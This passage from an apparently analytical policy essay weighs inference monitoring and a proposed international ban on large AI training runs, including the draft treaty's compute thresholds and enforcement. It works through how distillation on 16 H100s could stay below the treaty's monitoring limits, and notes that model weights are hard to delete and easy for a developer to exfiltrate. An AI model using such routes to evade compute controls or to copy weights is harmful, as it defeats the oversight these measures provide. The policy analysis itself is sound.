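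The method also cannot reach most of the people it would need to cover. According to the same paper, restrictions on running a dangerous model would be very difficult even if the model needed more than 64 leading chips, and probably infeasible if it ran on consumer hardware. Today's top open-weight models need about 13 leading chips. Monitoring inference makes sense for large cloud companies and for developers running huge teams of agents, because there are few of them and each can do a great deal. Extending it to every small cluster would require far more surveillance, and a determined attacker could still hide a cluster. The current American approach does not monitor inference at either scale. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk cover some closed frontier models but not, so far, open-weight ones.

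### An international ban on large training runs

If running models is so hard to control, governments could instead prevent developers from training dangerous ones. Several proposed treaties would do this with a compute threshold, though *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether to count only pretraining or also later training and inference. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

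| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Other training above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who see the code and data |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| More than 16 H100s, or chips with equivalent speed or memory, in one cluster | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

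The main limit is a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict what a new model can do before training it, and because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models with the same compute. For that reason, the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Existing models could keep running. Member countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

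The draft does not mention distillation, but it covers part of it because its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning. A developer training a large student from scratch would be limited to 10²⁴ FLOP. Above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would see the teacher's answers in the training data, and the developer could use only approved techniques. The research restrictions would also cover methods designed to get around the compute limits, which might include new kinds of distillation.

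Below 10²² FLOP, distillation would be almost unrestricted. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of its student took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of that. A developer could run the whole project on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that needs no monitoring. R1's weights fit in their memory at 8 bits per parameter. The chips could generate 4.3 billion tokens in two or three days at 10% utilisation, then fine-tune the student in about four more days at 40%. If the developer threw away nine answers out of ten, the project would take about a month. The draft apparently does not count the computation used to generate the answers, since this does not change any model's parameters. Its definition of a training run also does not make clear whether several successive runs on one model count together.

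The effects of a ban on large training runs depend on which models exist when it begins. A follower that downloads the best open-weight model already has its capabilities, and distillation would mainly help to fit them into a smaller model. If customers could still query the leaders' hosted models, followers could gradually improve open-weight models by fine-tuning them on the answers, while the leaders made no progress. The gap between hosted and open-weight models would probably shrink, and the safeguards on the hosted ones would offer less and less protection. The ban would therefore need access controls as well. Scher and colleagues mention cutting off countries outside the agreement from hosted models, but only as an optional measure.

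A student model can also surpass its teacher, as Inkling did on some tests, through reinforcement learning on its own successes. The ban would limit these gains, because reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and more than 10²³ FLOP of training on an existing model would be illegal. The ban would be much better at keeping the frontier from advancing than at keeping existing capabilities from spreading.

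### The need to act before dangerous models exist

Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, reaches the same conclusion in his August 2026 analysis without discussing distillation. He argues that a ban on training works only if it starts before anyone has built a catastrophically dangerous model. His definition includes models that could do much of the work of AI research and models that someone could modify into dangerous ones. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference, including on small clusters.

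Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because no government could prove to a rival that every copy was gone. Training a frontier model creates many copies of its weights on different machines, along with saved versions from earlier stages. The developer could also extract a copy from secure hardware more easily than an outside thief could.

Distillation strengthens this argument. Other developers could reproduce some of a dangerous hosted model's abilities by training on its answers, without stealing its weights. A government would therefore have to stop people from querying the model as well as from copying it, and deal with the answers developers had already collected.

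A ban would come too late to stop the spread of hacking skills that GLM-5.2's published weights already contain, but it might still come in time to prevent superintelligence, which is the draft's real target. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence substantially just by running. That judgement is less secure now that AI agents do much more of the leading companies' research, and Scher and colleagues also said that delay would make monitoring harder. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so governments should act early.

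### Objections to a ban

That last argument supports somewhat more than it is meant to. If nobody can identify the point of no return, nobody can rule out that it has already passed or that it is decades away. Barnett's immediate recommendations are less vulnerable to this objection, because tracking chips, improving monitoring and reporting capabilities would be useful in either case.

The draft has severe practical problems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to it. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find, although the draft would require countries to declare any cluster above 16. Countries may also refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres. Scher and colleagues point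 to the START treaties, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That is a reasonable precedent for large, declared facilities, but less so for small clusters, since two servers are much easier to hide than a missile.

Reliable monitoring built into chips could reduce the need for inspectors, but by one estimate it would take another two to five years to develop. An agreement reached before then would have to rely on inspectors in data centres, or on switching off chips that nobody could monitor well enough.

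Many people would also reject the draft even if it worked. It would mean forgoing the benefits of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. It would also restrict research that has nothing to do with weapons, have governments track and interview researchers, and give the United States and China a veto over the rules for everyone else. Scher and colleagues grant that it could help authoritarian governments, but reply that superintelligence would concentrate far more power, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That reply is strong for people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it would be accepting surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.
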